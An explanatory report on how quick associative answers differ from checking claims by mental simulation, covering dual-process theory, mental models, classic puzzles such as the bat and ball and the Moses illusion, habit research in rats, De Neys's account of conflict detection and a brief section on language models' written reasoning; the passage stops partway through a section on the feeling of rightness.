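# Checking Claims by Internal Simulation, and Why Quick Associative Answers Fail on Tricky Cases

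## The question and the terms it needs

In mental simulation, a person builds an internal model of a situation and runs it forward to see what happens, for instance to plan a route or check whether a claim can be true. People often skip this work because an answer comes to mind as soon as they read the question. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how such quick answers relate to slower thinking, mostly under the name of dual-process theory. The same problem now arises for language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from enormous amounts of text which words and ideas go together. The central question is whether a system that does not simulate can reliably tell when its first answer is misleading.

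### Five gears in a row

Five gears mesh in a straight row, and gear 1 turns clockwise. Someone says that gear 5 turns anticlockwise. Is that right?

Anyone who has handled gears has learned that meshing gears turn opposite ways. The word "mesh" calls up "opposite", the opposite of clockwise is anticlockwise, and so the claim sounds right. This is association, a learned link by which one thing, such as a word or a type of question, calls up another without any model of the situation. The quick answer is the first answer that association produces. A cue is the salient feature of the question that is linked to that answer, here the meshing.

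Simulation takes longer. Gear 1 turns clockwise and its teeth push gear 2 anticlockwise. Gear 2 pushes gear 3 clockwise, gear 3 pushes gear 4 anticlockwise, and gear 4 pushes gear 5 clockwise, so the claim is false. To simulate this, a person needs a situation model, an internal representation of what is where, how the parts connect and what can happen next.

A rule gives the same result, with no need to imagine the gears turning. Each contact between two gears reverses the direction, and there are n − 1 contacts between gear 1 and gear n. Every odd-numbered gear, including gear 5, therefore turns the same way as gear 1, and every even-numbered gear turns the opposite way. This report uses "inference" in a narrow sense, to mean deriving an answer from the premises by a rule, without stepping through the situation.

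The quick answer, "opposite to gear 1", rests on the true belief that meshing gears turn opposite ways. It is correct for gears 2 and 4 but wrong for gears 3 and 5. Gears 3 and 5 are tricky cases, meaning cases in which the cue that usually gives the right answer gives the wrong one. Someone who always says "opposite" will look competent if asked only about gears 2 and 4. A right answer is therefore weak evidence of how a person reached it, which is one reason psychologists have used imagined gears in experiments.

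The rule can also fail. If the row is bent into a ring so that gear 5 also meshes with gear 1, the whole ring jams, because the gears between them make gears 1 and 5 turn the same way, while their new contact requires them to turn opposite ways. Someone who recites "odd-numbered gears turn like gear 1" will still answer "clockwise", because they are using "odd number" as another cue. Imagining the gears turning reveals the jam, provided that the imagined ring includes the new contact.

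Checking a claim means comparing it with the situation it describes to find out whether it holds, fails or remains open. How natural the claim sounds is irrelevant. Claims can be checked by simulation or by inference, and either can be done badly.

### Dual-process theory

Dual-process theories divide thinking into fast, automatic processes and slower ones that depend on working memory, which holds the few items a person is working on. The division is much older than the theories, and Evans and Stanovich point out in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013) that many writers arrived at it independently.

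For reasoning, the usual starting point is a 1975 paper by Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans. Wason had devised a puzzle with four cards, which show A, D, 3 and 7, and a rule that if there is an A on one side of a card, there is a 3 on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to find out whether the rule is true. The answer is A and 7, because a 7 with an A on its back would break the rule. Around 10% of people choose that pair. Most choose A alone or A and 3, the cards mentioned in the rule, and explain their choice by appealing to the logic of the task. Wason and Evans suspected that the explanation came after the choice. In a follow-up experiment, they gave separate groups different solutions, told each group that its solution was correct, and asked people to justify it. People tended to find reasons for whichever solution they had been given, and were generally confident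 in those reasons.

Steven Sloman's *The empirical case for two systems of reasoning* (1996) draws the division between an associative system, which works by similarity and by what has occurred together in time, and a rule-based system, which operates on symbols with logical content. Both can work on the same problem at once and reach different solutions. In 1999 Keith Stanovich brought about a dozen theories together under the neutral labels System 1 and System 2, which Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made famous.

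Stanovich and Evans have both since stopped using the terms "System 1" and "System 2". "System 1" suggests a single mechanism, but automatic processes include emotional reactions, conditioned responses and well-practised skills, which may have little in common in the brain. "System 2" also suggests a single mechanism, whereas Evans compares it to an ad hoc committee that forms for one problem and then disbands. Kaj Sotala's essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* quotes the comparison. Many researchers now write of Type 1 and Type 2 processing, terms that distinguish two kinds of process without specifying how many systems carry them out.

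The new names came with a much shorter definition. For Evans and Stanovich, Type 1 processes are autonomous, meaning that they run whenever their trigger appears, and they need very little working memory. Type 2 processes need working memory and allow what Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling, the ability to keep an imagined situation separate from the real one. Sotala's essay illustrates decoupling with an apple in a tree. A person can imagine throwing a stone and the apple dropping without believing that the real apple has dropped.

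On this view, the other traits on the familiar lists (fast or slow, unconscious or conscious, associative or rule-based) are correlates that may be missing in a given case. The psychologists David Melnikoff and John Bargh argue against the idea that the traits come in two fixed sets. They use the example of a skilled typist, who hits the keys without conscious monitoring but only after forming the intention to type something.

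Evans and Stanovich also reject the popular beliefs that Type 1 processing causes every error and that Type 2 processing always leads to the truth, since a person may carefully apply the wrong rule. Nor do they think speed proves that a process was Type 1. In their view, Type 1 processing supplies a default answer, which Type 2 processing may or may not step in to change. Sloman proposed instead that both kinds run in parallel from the start. Evans and Stanovich object that the fast process would then have to wait for the slow one before any conflict between them could be resolved.

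Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer argue that intuitive and deliberate judgments both follow rules, so there is no need to assume two kinds of process. Evans and Stanovich answer with experiments in which people reason under time pressure or while holding something else in memory. People's answers then shift towards the particular bias that the theory predicts, whereas errors should be more random if those burdens only made the task harder. This is decent evidence that some part of good reasoning draws on a limited resource, but much weaker evidence that this part is simulation, since applying a rule from memory can use up the same resource.

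### The idea of an inner model

The idea that minds run models goes back to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that people carry a "small-scale model" of the world in their heads. In *Reasoning about possibilities*, Johnson-Laird and Ragni (2024) describe this model as running faster than real time, so that its results are ready before a person has to act. Craik judged a model by how it works, and in a passage reprinted on the website Farnam Street, he asked only for a "similar relation-structure to that of the process it imitates". His example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and gears that looks nothing like the sea but works the same way in the respects that matter.

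Craik thought that people reason with verbal rules rather than with such models. Decades later, Philip Johnson-Laird proposed that people do reason with models, but he set a stricter standard than Craik's. He required a mental model to be iconic, meaning that its structure corresponds as far as possible to the structure of what it represents. An imagined row of five gears meets this standard because it has five parts in the right order. The tide predictor would fail it because no two of its parts are related as the moon is to the earth. Whether a system "has a model" can thus depend on whose standard one applies, and the difference becomes important when the system is a neural network that nobody can simply look into.

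The word "simulation" is no more settled. Reilly, Shain and colleagues (2024), in *What we mean when we say semantic*, had a panel of 52 scholars vote on definitions for 17 disputed terms, including "simulation". For checking claims, it can simply mean setting up a model of a situation, running it forward and reading off what happens. *Modeling complexity* reports a similar minimal description by the philosopher of science Nancy Nersessian, in which the model represents relations in space and time, the things and processes involved, and other relevant information such as what causes what.

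Johnson-Laird's theory also specifies what a check can establish. *Causal reasoning with mental models* grades a conclusion by how many models of the premises it holds in. A conclusion that holds in all of them is necessary, one that holds in most is probable, and one that holds in at least one model is possible. A single model in which the conclusion fails is a counterexample, which shows that the conclusion does not necessarily follow.

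In the gear problem, the description gives every relevant detail, so one model is enough to check the claim. Suppose instead that the number of gears is unspecified and the claim is that the last gear turns anticlockwise. This is true for a row of four but false for a row of five, so the claim is only possible. Someone who pictured only four gears would wrongly accept it, even if they simulated those gears correctly.

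### Three contrasts that people run together

Writers on this subject easily conflate "fast", "associative" and "thoughtless". *How Do We Tell an Association From a Rule?* (Gigerenzer and Regier, 1996), a reply to Sloman, criticizes him for treating several different distinctions as one. The rule that two things together cannot be more probable than either one alone takes a single step to apply, although rule-based thinking is supposed to be sequential. Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities, combine many soft constraints at once, as an associative system should, but explicitly follow the rules of probability. Gigerenzer and Regier suggest that Sloman choose one definition, similarity plus closeness in time, and use it consistently.

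At least three contrasts need to be kept separate. The contrast between fast and slow is only about how long an answer takes. The contrast between associative and rule-governed is about the operation that produces the answer. The contrast between model-free and model-based is about whether the system represents the situation and what would follow from each action. This last pair of terms comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent learns from reward. A model-free agent keeps a running score for each action, based on the rewards that followed it in the past. A model-based agent works out where each action would lead. If a bridge closes on the usual way home, a model-based agent that learns of the closure can choose another road at once, while a model-free agent has to reach the closed bridge, perhaps several times, before the usual route's score falls far enough for it to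 switch.

Psychologists draw a similar contrast. *Agency, Ownership and the Potential Space* quotes Edward Tolman, who denied that "simple one-to-one switches" connect what an animal perceives to what it does. He proposed a map of the surroundings instead. Evans and Stanovich distinguish choices based on reasoning about future consequences, or on simulating them, from choices driven by past learning and the strength of associations.

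The gear problem shows how the contrasts come apart.

| How someone reaches an answer about gear 5 | Speed | Operation | Model of the row? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mesh" calls up "opposite" | Fast | Associative | No |
| Recalling that odd-numbered gears turn like gear 1 | Fast | Rule | No |
| Turning the gears in imagination, one after another | Slow | A rule at each contact | Yes |
| Hunting for reasons to back the quick answer | Slow | Largely associative | No |

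Slow thinking is not always simulation. Working out 17 × 24 on paper is slow and careful, but it doesn't represent a situation. The people who justified whatever card choice they had been handed were also thinking, in a sense, but they put their effort into defending it. A quick answer can also be right. If every question about gears concerned two neighbouring gears, "they turn in opposite directions" would always be correct, and simulating them would waste effort.

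It is less clear whether simulation must be slow. Evans and Stanovich list mental simulation among the defining features of Type 2 processing, but Johnson-Laird and Ragni distinguish deliberative models from intuitive ones, which people build immediately and without using working memory for intermediate results. If they are right, someone who has merely understood the sentence about the gears already has a rough model of the row, even without imagining the gears turning. People's quick answers would then be a poor guide to what association can do alone, because people would nearly always have some kind of model as well.

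### Language models

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, that engineers train to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. It produces a reply by predicting one piece, adding it to the text, and predicting again. Developers usually train the network further to answer questions and follow instructions.

A system that learned only which text follows which is not necessarily purely associative. Training strengthens whatever internal process predicts well. Links between words are enough to predict a great deal of text, but the right way to continue a puzzle about gears depends on how the gears turn, so a network that somehow tracked the gears would predict better still. Experiments are needed to find out whether networks do this.

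Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write such steps at length. Asked about the gears, a model might give the quick answer, "yes", which is wrong. Language models do make errors of this kind. The model might instead write that gear 1 turns clockwise, gear 2 anticlockwise, gear 3 clockwise and so on down the row, and then correctly reject the claim.

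The written steps look exactly like a simulation, and they may be one, with each line recording the state of one more gear. The same lines could also come from a habit of alternating two words until the count reaches five. That habit works perfectly for a straight row, but on the ring of five gears it would produce equally tidy steps and the wrong answer.

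## How a quick associative answer is produced and when it misleads

A man wants to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and he asks a friend whether to walk or drive. The short distance is a cue that brings "walk" to mind at once. But the car has to get there too, so he must drive. This requirement is a hidden constraint, an unstated condition that rules out the answer the cue suggests.

### From cue to answer

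The friend's quick answer forms in roughly four steps. The friend picks out a few features of the question, especially the short distance. Each feature reminds the friend of answers that have gone with it before. The friend settles on the answer with the most support and, because it came easily, feels sure of it. These steps may overlap in a real brain, but they help show where the answer can go wrong.

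Kahneman (2003), in *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, uses the word "accessibility" for the ease with which a thought comes to mind. Salience makes a thought more accessible, so people who see a large green letter beside a small blue one think of "green" first. Context also affects accessibility. People read an ambiguous shape as a letter when it is among letters and as a number when it is among numbers. If they see only one of the two arrangements, they don't notice that the shape is ambiguous. Kahneman thinks that intuitive judgment hides ambiguity in the same way. One answer comes to mind without the alternatives, so the person has no particular reason to doubt it.

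People can also be too confident in an answer because it came to mind easily. Kelley and Lindsay found in 1993 that people who had recently read a related but wrong name were more likely to give it as an answer, such as "Hickok" for Buffalo Bill's surname (Cody). They concluded that people treat the ease of retrieving an answer as a sign that they know it.

### Answering an easier question

In 2002 Kahneman and Shane Frederick proposed a general account of such errors, called attribute substitution. A person sets out to judge one property of a thing but instead judges another that comes to mind more readily, usually without noticing the switch. In one of Kahneman's examples, Fritz Strack and colleagues asked students how happy they were with life and how many dates they had had in the past month. The correlation between the answers was 0.12 when the happiness question came first and 0.66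 when the dating question came first. Kahneman's explanation is that the dating question called up students' feelings about their love lives, and many then reported those feelings as their happiness.

Kahneman and Amos Tversky published a more direct test of the idea in 1973. They described a graduate student, Tom W., as orderly, unsympathetic and fond of corny puns. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another group ranked the fields by how likely he was to be studying them. The researchers told this second group that the description came from unreliable tests, so the group should have relied mostly on the size of each field. Yet the average rankings for likelihood and resemblance correlated at 0.98, while likelihood and estimated field size correlated at −0.63. The second group had apparently judged similarity instead of probability.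 However, Kahneman and Tversky had written the description to fit the smaller fields, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often the same substitution would mislead people about an ordinary student.

Frederick's best-known puzzle shows substitution in a sum. Together a bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat is $1 dearer than the ball. What is the price of the ball? Most people think of 10 cents. If the ball costs *b* dollars, the bat costs *b* + 1.00, and so:

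*b* + (*b* + 1.00) = 1.10

2*b* = 0.10

*b* = 0.05

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The answer "10 cents" solves a different equation, 1.00 + *b* = 1.10, in which the bat costs $1 rather than $1 more than the ball.

Kahneman reports that half of 93 Princeton students got the puzzle wrong, as did 56% of 293 University of Michigan students. In *From bias to sound intuiting*, Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021) gave it to people online, and only 21.2% of the 104 who did not already know the solution got it right.

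The algebra alone can't explain these results. Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, compares the puzzle with one in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. The equation has the same form, and the bagel costs 12 cents, but people make far fewer mistakes. A sum of $1.10 splits easily into a dollar and 10 cents. Splitting 37 cents into 13 and 24 is less obvious, so even the corresponding wrong answer, 24 cents, takes some work. Frederick also found that people who answered "10 cents" thought the puzzle was easier. They guessed that 92% of people would get it right, while those who correctly answered "5 cents" guessed 62%.

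The essay *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* describes a 2013 draft paper in which Meyer, Spunt and Frederick asked people to recall the puzzle from memory. Of those who had answered "5 cents", 94% recalled it correctly, compared with 61% of those who had answered "10 cents". This partly supports substitution, since some people who answered "10 cents" may have misread the question. But most of them still remembered the words "more than the ball", so they had read the condition and failed to use it.

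The essay also gives a version that makes the structure easy to see. A centred block of text is 100 columns wide, or 110 with its margins. How wide is one margin? The arithmetic is the same, but anyone who pictures the page sees two margins and halves the 10. Whether people abandon "10 cents" once they have thought of it is a separate question, though Andrew Meyer of CUHK Business School calls such first conclusions "very sticky".

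### The Moses illusion

In 1981 Erickson and Mattson asked people, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people answer "two", even if they know that the ark was Noah's. This error, called the Moses illusion, is a purer case than the bat and ball because answering correctly takes no calculation, only knowledge the person already has.

Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, review evidence against three explanations of the illusion. People told to answer the gist of the question were faster and made fewer errors than people told to catch the mistakes. This suggests that people don't notice the mistake and politely ignore it, because then pointing it out should be easier than overlooking it. They also spend at least as long reading "Moses" when they miss the error as when they catch it, so they don't seem to skip over the name. Studying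 the relevant facts beforehand made people faster and more accurate but no better at spotting the false names, so failure to retrieve the fact about Noah doesn't seem to explain the illusion either.

The remaining explanation is partial matching, in which a question matches a stored fact when enough of their features overlap. Moses and Noah are both old, bearded men from the Bible with a story about water, so people accept "Moses" in a question about the ark. They would not accept "Nixon," because he shares almost nothing with that story. The overlap does not have to be in meaning. *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* reports that people usually accept a question about what Louis Armstrong said when he stepped onto the moon, although they know he was a jazz musician. He and the astronaut Neil Armstrong have little in common except a surname.

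Kamas and colleagues tried to make people better at catching the false names. In one experiment, people studied sentences about the relevant facts before the test. They missed 24% of the false names if the sentences had the true name in capitals ("NOAH"), and 33% if the answer was in capitals ("TWO"). But those who had seen "NOAH" were also somewhat more likely to reject sound questions. They had become more suspicious in general, and a statistical analysis that accounted for this showed no reliable improvement in telling good questions from bad. Treating an ordinary question as a tricky one is called over-application, and it can make a person look more perceptive on any test that contains only tricky questions.

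A subtler hint worked better. When the preceding question drew attention to a feature that distinguishes the true name from the false one, people missed 30% of the false names, compared with 41–42% otherwise, and they did not become more suspicious of sound questions. Which features are active in memory therefore seems to matter, and general vigilance does not reliably activate the useful ones. Missing the error can also lead to mistakes later. In another of the group's experiments, people who had seen a false name gave it as the answer to a later, simple question 13.8% of the time, compared with 2.7% for people who had seen the true name.

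### When a stored value goes out of date

Animal psychologists can test whether an action depends on its expected result by making the result worthless. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. They then made one group averse to the food they had worked for and a control group averse to the other food. When they let the rats press the lever again, they delivered no food, so the rats could not learn during the test that pressing had become pointless.

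The rats that disliked the earned food pressed less than the controls. A simple association between the lever and pressing would not produce this difference, since both groups had the same history with the lever. The rats' behaviour must have depended on which food the lever produced and how much they now valued it.

Long training can remove this sensitivity. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) explains this change by contrasting model-free and model-based learning. Suppose the food is worth 1. A model-free learner attaches the value 1 to pressing the lever and keeps no record of which food produced it. A model-based learner stores the steps separately: pressing delivers food to a tray, going to the tray gets the food, and the food is worth 1. When the food becomes disgusting, its value drops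 to 0. The model-based learner follows the steps and finds that pressing is now worth 0 as well. The model-free value stays at 1 until the animal presses the lever and eats the food again.

Daw and colleagues suggest that the brain relies on whichever method is less uncertain. Working through the steps makes better use of limited experience, but it takes effort and each step can add error. After long training, the stored value becomes the more reliable guide to a distant reward, if the world stays much the same. Studies of brain damage in rats support the idea of separate mechanisms. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum stay sensitive to the food's value despite long training, while damage to part of the prefrontal cortex removes that sensitivity even after moderate training.

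The evidence that long training does this to people is weaker. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes the effect as repeatedly replicated in animals and humans. But *The evaluation of devaluation* lists several failed attempts to repeat an influential human experiment by Tricomi and colleagues, and reports another, from a preregistered study that used money instead of food. It attributes some apparent habits in these experiments to a procedure that hadn't properly devalued the reward.

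A rat's lever press and a friend's advice about a car wash may not come from the same mechanism. But the rat example shows that a stored value contains no information about why an action used to be good, so examining the value more closely can't reveal that the reason no longer holds.

### What an average conceals

A test might have 1,000 questions about short trips. Walking is the right answer to 980 of them, and in the other 20 the traveller has to bring something too heavy to carry, such as a car. Someone who always answers "walk" would score 98% overall but get all 20 tricky cases wrong.

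Someone else might get all 20 tricky cases right and miss 20 of the ordinary ones, which also gives a score of 98%. The two people would give opposite advice at the car wash despite having the same average. A small random sample wouldn't reliably distinguish them either, because 50 questions drawn from the 1,000 have more than a one-in-three chance of including no tricky cases.

Experience may not correct the person who always says "walk" either, because every ordinary question strengthens the link between nearness and walking, and ordinary questions outnumber tricky ones by 49 to 1.

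### A weight or a veto

Noticing the constraint may not be enough to correct the answer, depending on how the person then uses it. Suppose that it counts as just one more consideration, and that considerations add up in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds in an answer's favour. Zero log-odds means an even chance, and each extra unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Suppose nearness adds 5 to "walk" and the need to bring the car subtracts 3. These numbers are invented, but researchers have measured decision curves of this kind in language models.

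| | Log-odds of "walk" | Probability of "walk" |
|---|---|---|
| Nearness alone | 5 | 99.3% |
| Nearness, with the constraint weighed | 5 − 3 = 2 | 88% |
| A longer trip, with the constraint weighed | 1 − 3 = −2 | 12% |
| Any distance, with the constraint as a veto | ruled out | 0% |

Weighing the constraint makes "walk" less likely, but "walk" still wins easily. On the longer trip, where nearness adds only 1, the same person correctly says "drive" and may seem to have understood the problem. But the constraint applied just as much at 50 metres, and the answer changed only because the trip was longer.

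A veto, by contrast, removes "walk" from the options before any weighing begins, so a short distance or any other reason to walk has no effect. Giving the constraint a heavier weight produces the same answer only in some cases. If the constraint subtracted 8 instead of 3, the total at 50 metres would be −3, and "drive" would win. But if sunshine and a lack of parking together added 4, the total would rise to +1 and "walk" would win again.

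To apply the veto correctly, the friend still has to work out where the car is. If the man left his car at the car wash that morning and is going to collect it, he should walk. A veto triggered by the words "car wash" would be just another association, though a very strong one, and it would give the wrong answer here.

### The case for trusting the quick answer

Gerd Gigerenzer and others defend heuristics, the simple shortcuts behind many quick answers. They judge a shortcut by how well it suits the environment in which people use it. Where nearly every short trip is best made on foot, "it's near, so walk" is an excellent rule. It also takes almost no effort, and people would gain very little by reasoning out every trip to the corner shop.

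Kahneman and Tversky (1974) called heuristics "quite useful" in general but warned that they sometimes lead to severe errors. Kahneman, though often cast as a critic of quick intuitive answers, also regards the chess master who sees a mate in three at a glance as using intuition. Drummond and Niv (2024) make a similar point about habits. A person may absent-mindedly turn towards an old address out of a habit that formed because that turn used to lead home.

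Partial matching is equally justified, because questions rarely repeat the exact wording in which someone learned a fact, and faces never look quite the same twice. Kamas and colleagues describe S., a man with an extraordinary memory whom the psychologist Alexander Luria studied. S. had trouble recognising faces because they kept changing. If memory required an exact match, people would reject "Moses" but might also fail to recognise a friend with a new expression.

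Suppose that properly checking the question for each of the 1,000 trips takes one minute and always gives the right answer. Checking them all takes 1,000 minutes and prevents 20 errors, or 50 minutes per error. Walking to a car wash by mistake wastes only a couple of minutes, so it makes sense to trust the cue even though it is occasionally wrong. If each error wasted a whole day, checking everything would be the better policy. The calculation also depends on tricky cases staying rare, and a swindler or an examiner can make them as common as they like.

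Even where the defence succeeds, it justifies only a policy for all 1,000 questions. The friend can't use it to identify the 20 tricky ones, because the cue is present in every question with the same 98% record. Identifying them would require another signal, though it wouldn't need to be very precise. If it picked out 100 questions that included all 20 tricky ones, checking those would take 100 minutes instead of 1,000 and would prevent every error.

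## How people notice that a quick answer may be wrong

The signal people use to decide which quick answers to check has to come before they check them, so it can't depend on already knowing the correct answer.

### The regress problem

If careful thinking, or deliberation, begins when the quick answer conflicts with the answer that deliberation would give, a person would need to have deliberated already to notice the conflict. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (2023), the psychologist Wim De Neys argues that this circular reasoning has troubled dual-process theory for decades. He examines the usual solutions and finds that most have the same problem.

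One explanation is that an effortless kind of deliberation monitors quick answers and triggers the demanding kind when necessary. But if the effortless kind can work out the correct answer, the demanding kind is unnecessary, and if it can't, it has nothing to compare the quick answer with. Adding a third system to compare the outputs of the other two doesn't help, because it must wait for the slow one to finish. Sloman's proposal that both kinds of thinking always run together removes the need for a signal to start deliberating, but people would then have to spend effort deliberating on every question.

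De Neys finds only one consistent option, which is that people with a quick answer never start deliberating unless something outside them prompts it. That might explain why people get the bat-and-ball puzzle wrong, but not why 32% get it right. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* takes that figure from an analysis of 118 studies.

De Neys rejects an assumption he calls exclusivity, which is that only deliberation can produce certain answers. If he is right, the correct answer can sometimes come to mind quickly too, and a quick process can detect that two answers are competing.

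### Competing intuitions

One of his examples uses two trays of marbles. The small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and the large tray holds 100, nine of them red. Drawing a red marble wins a prize. The small tray gives a better chance of winning, 10% against 9%, but people often choose the large one because it has more red marbles. People who studied fractions for years at school may also feel somewhat drawn to the small tray.

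De Neys gives each of these intuitions a strength between 0 and 1, and defines uncertainty as

*U* = 1 − |*I*₁ − *I*₂|

where *I*₁ and *I*₂ are the two strengths. The closer they are, the greater the uncertainty. Deliberation starts when *U* rises above a threshold and stops when it falls below. The table uses invented strengths and a threshold of 0.7.

| What comes to mind | Strengths | *U* | Deliberation? |
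|---|---|---|---|
| "Large", with a faint pull to "small" | 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.3 | No |
| "Large" and "small", both strongly | 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.8 | Yes |
| "Large" alone | 0.9 and 0 | 0.1 | No |
| Nothing | 0 and 0 | 1 | Yes |

In the top row, the person has a slight doubt but answers "large" anyway. Someone who thinks only of "large" is just as wrong and has even less doubt. People deliberate when they know nothing relevant, but not when they know only the misleading cue.

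Deliberation then changes the strengths. Suppose the person with strengths of 0.9 for "large" and 0.7 for "small" looks for a reason to choose the large tray and decides that more red marbles must mean more chances. "Small" drops to 0.5, *U* falls to 0.6, and the person stops deliberating, with the wrong answer. If the reason had seemed poor and "large" had dropped to 0.8 instead, *U* would have risen to 0.9 and the person would have kept thinking. In this model, people stop when they no longer feel torn, whether or not they are right.

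De Neys offers the formula as a first sketch. The formula gives two weak intuitions of strength 0.1 the same uncertainty as two strong ones of 0.9, so he suggests that *U* might also be multiplied by both strengths. The weak pair would then score 0.01 and the strong pair 0.81. But the product is zero whenever either intuition is missing, so the new formula would no longer explain why people deliberate about a problem that triggers no intuition.

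In one of the 34 commentaries published with the article, David Grüning and Joachim Krueger raise another difficulty, which is that several intuitions may support the same answer. In their example, a cupcake has one intuition in its favour, with a strength of 0.8 for taste, while an apple has two, with strengths of 0.6 for taste and 0.5 for health. The cupcake wins if only the strongest intuition for each food counts, but the apple wins by 1.1 to 0.8 if the strengths are added together. De Neys agrees that only experiments can settle which rule is right.

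### Answering the same question twice

Experimenters can test whether correct answers come quickly by using the two-response method, which Valerie Thompson and colleagues introduced in 2011. People answer each problem twice. They give the first answer as fast as they can, usually under a deadline and while holding something else in memory. They then see the problem again and can take as long as they like to answer.

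Laura Charbit and colleagues used the method with more than 300 French school students, about half aged around 12 and the rest around 17. Petrova (2026), in *How cognitive ability and logical intuition evolve during middle and high school*, describes one of the problems they used. A study includes 995 accountants and five clowns, and a person picked from it at random is funny. The students had three seconds to say whether that person is an accountant or a clown, while remembering a grid of symbols.

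The person is more likely to be an accountant, even though "funny" suggests a clown. If all five clowns are funny and so is one in ten of the 995 accountants, there are about 100 funny accountants, and the probability that the person is an accountant is about 95%. "Clown" would be the better answer only if fewer than one accountant in 199 were funny.

Bence Bago and De Neys found that, among adults who gave the right final answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle and other classic problems, more had been right the first time than had corrected themselves. On the traditional view, people who answer such problems correctly should start with the tempting answer and then correct it.

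This result is consistent with most quick answers being wrong. Suppose that of 100 people, 70 are wrong both times, 20 are right both times and 10 correct themselves. Two thirds of the correct final answers (20 of 30) were correct from the start, but only 20% of the quick answers were correct. Boissin and colleagues note that correct quick answers to these problems are rare overall.

A critic can always object that people deliberated a little before their first answer. De Neys concedes that no experiment can rule this out, because dual-process theory doesn't specify how many seconds of thought count as deliberation. He replies that shorter deadlines and heavier memory loads usually leave the results unchanged. He also cites a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll in which such constraints reduced accuracy on a wide range of reasoning problems only from 62% to 52%.

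Researchers still dispute the size of the effect. Nick Byrd, a cognitive scientist, reports in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* that Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick are unconvinced that most correct answers to the puzzle are intuitive. In Byrd's own research, people thought aloud, and the rate of correct answers given without reflection ranged from about 20% to 80%, with the higher rates on the bat and ball. It seems safe to conclude that some people get the puzzle right without deliberating, but they may not work it out in the same way as people who deliberate. When Bago and De Neys asked people to justify their answers, people often struggled to explain correct first answers but could usually explain correct answers given after deliberation.

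### Doubt behind a wrong answer

People who give the wrong answer may also sense that something is wrong. To test this, researchers compare a tricky problem with a version in which the tempting answer is correct. In the marble problem, they put 11 red marbles in the large tray instead of nine. The large tray, which is the tempting choice, then has better odds as well as more red marbles.

Most studies find that people who give the wrong answer to the tricky version take longer and are less confident than on the easy version, so they seem to notice more than the number of red marbles. The difference also appears under time pressure or memory load, which suggests that the doubt doesn't come from deliberation. De Neys acknowledges that some studies have failed to find the difference.

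This drop in confidence doesn't contradict Frederick's finding that people who answered "10 cents" thought the puzzle was easier than those who answered "5 cents" did. People who get a tricky problem wrong can be less sure of themselves than on an easy version and still be more sure than the people who get it right. An average drop also doesn't mean that everyone had doubts, since it could come from a minority who were very unsure.

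### What sets off the doubt

De Neys attributes the doubt to a quick grasp of the correct principle, such as the importance of proportions. Handley, Ghasemi and Bialek (2023), in *Illusory intuitions*, suspect that it often comes from something shallower, although they had earlier found that logic affects quick judgments. When they asked people only whether a conclusion was believable, its logical validity still influenced the answers, as if people had drawn the inference automatically.

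Later experiments by Ghasemi and colleagues changed their minds. In the valid arguments, the wording of the conclusion matched the wording of the premises, as in "If it rained, the grass is wet; it rained; so the grass is wet." Invalid arguments can have the same match. An example is "If it rained, the grass is wet; the grass is wet; so it rained", which is invalid because someone may have used a sprinkler. Invalid arguments with a match produced the same effect as valid ones. Training in logic made people better at judging validity when asked to, but the match influenced their judgments of believability as before.

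De Neys replies that practice with a principle should leave some trace of it in the quick answer. He thinks it unlikely that people in so many fields have all learned a cue that only happens to go with the correct response, though he accepts that the question is open. For simple logical arguments, the experiments on matching seem to count against his view, because they separate validity from the surface cue and the effect follows the cue. They don't settle what happens with marbles or moral dilemmas. If the signal that a quick answer may be wrong also relies on surface cues, it will have its own tricky cases, in which it fails to appear when it should or appears without good reason.

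Maryna Kołeczek and Maciej Sekerdej raise a more basic objection. They doubt that the correct answer could be there from the start, because "5 cents" requires a calculation, and a version with different numbers requires a new one. They suggest that the competing intuition is often just "not 10 cents", or a feeling that algebra would be safer than a guess. People may have learned to be suspicious of riddles, for example.

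This proposal is probably the more plausible one for the bat-and-ball problem, since it requires much less of quick thinking. But someone who is suspicious of anything that looks like a riddle will doubt easy questions too, as did the people in Kamas and colleagues' Moses experiments who had seen "NOAH" in capitals.

Kołeczek and Sekerdej propose adding disfluency, the sense that thinking is not going smoothly, as a general trigger for deliberation. De Neys objects that this leaves the disfluency itself unexplained. When nothing outside the person, such as a difficult font, has made the problem harder, the only cause he sees is a competing intuition.

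Mike Oaksford, another commentator, doubts that the two answers need two kinds of thinking. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, 10 cents is the price of two balls, so a person who reaches it is halfway through the correct calculation. The answer may feel wrong because the person has stopped too early. Brett Hayes and colleagues would also drop the distinction, and describe reasoning as gradually gathering evidence for each option until one has enough. De Neys considers this a separate dispute, because a theory with one kind of thinking must still explain when people think for longer.

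### The feeling of rightness

Valerie Thompson proposed in 2009 that every quick answer comes with a feeling of rightness, a sense of how likely the answer is to be correct. People tend to reconsider an answer when this feeling is weak. The feeling is stronger when the answer comes quickly and easily, and weaker when another answer competes with it.

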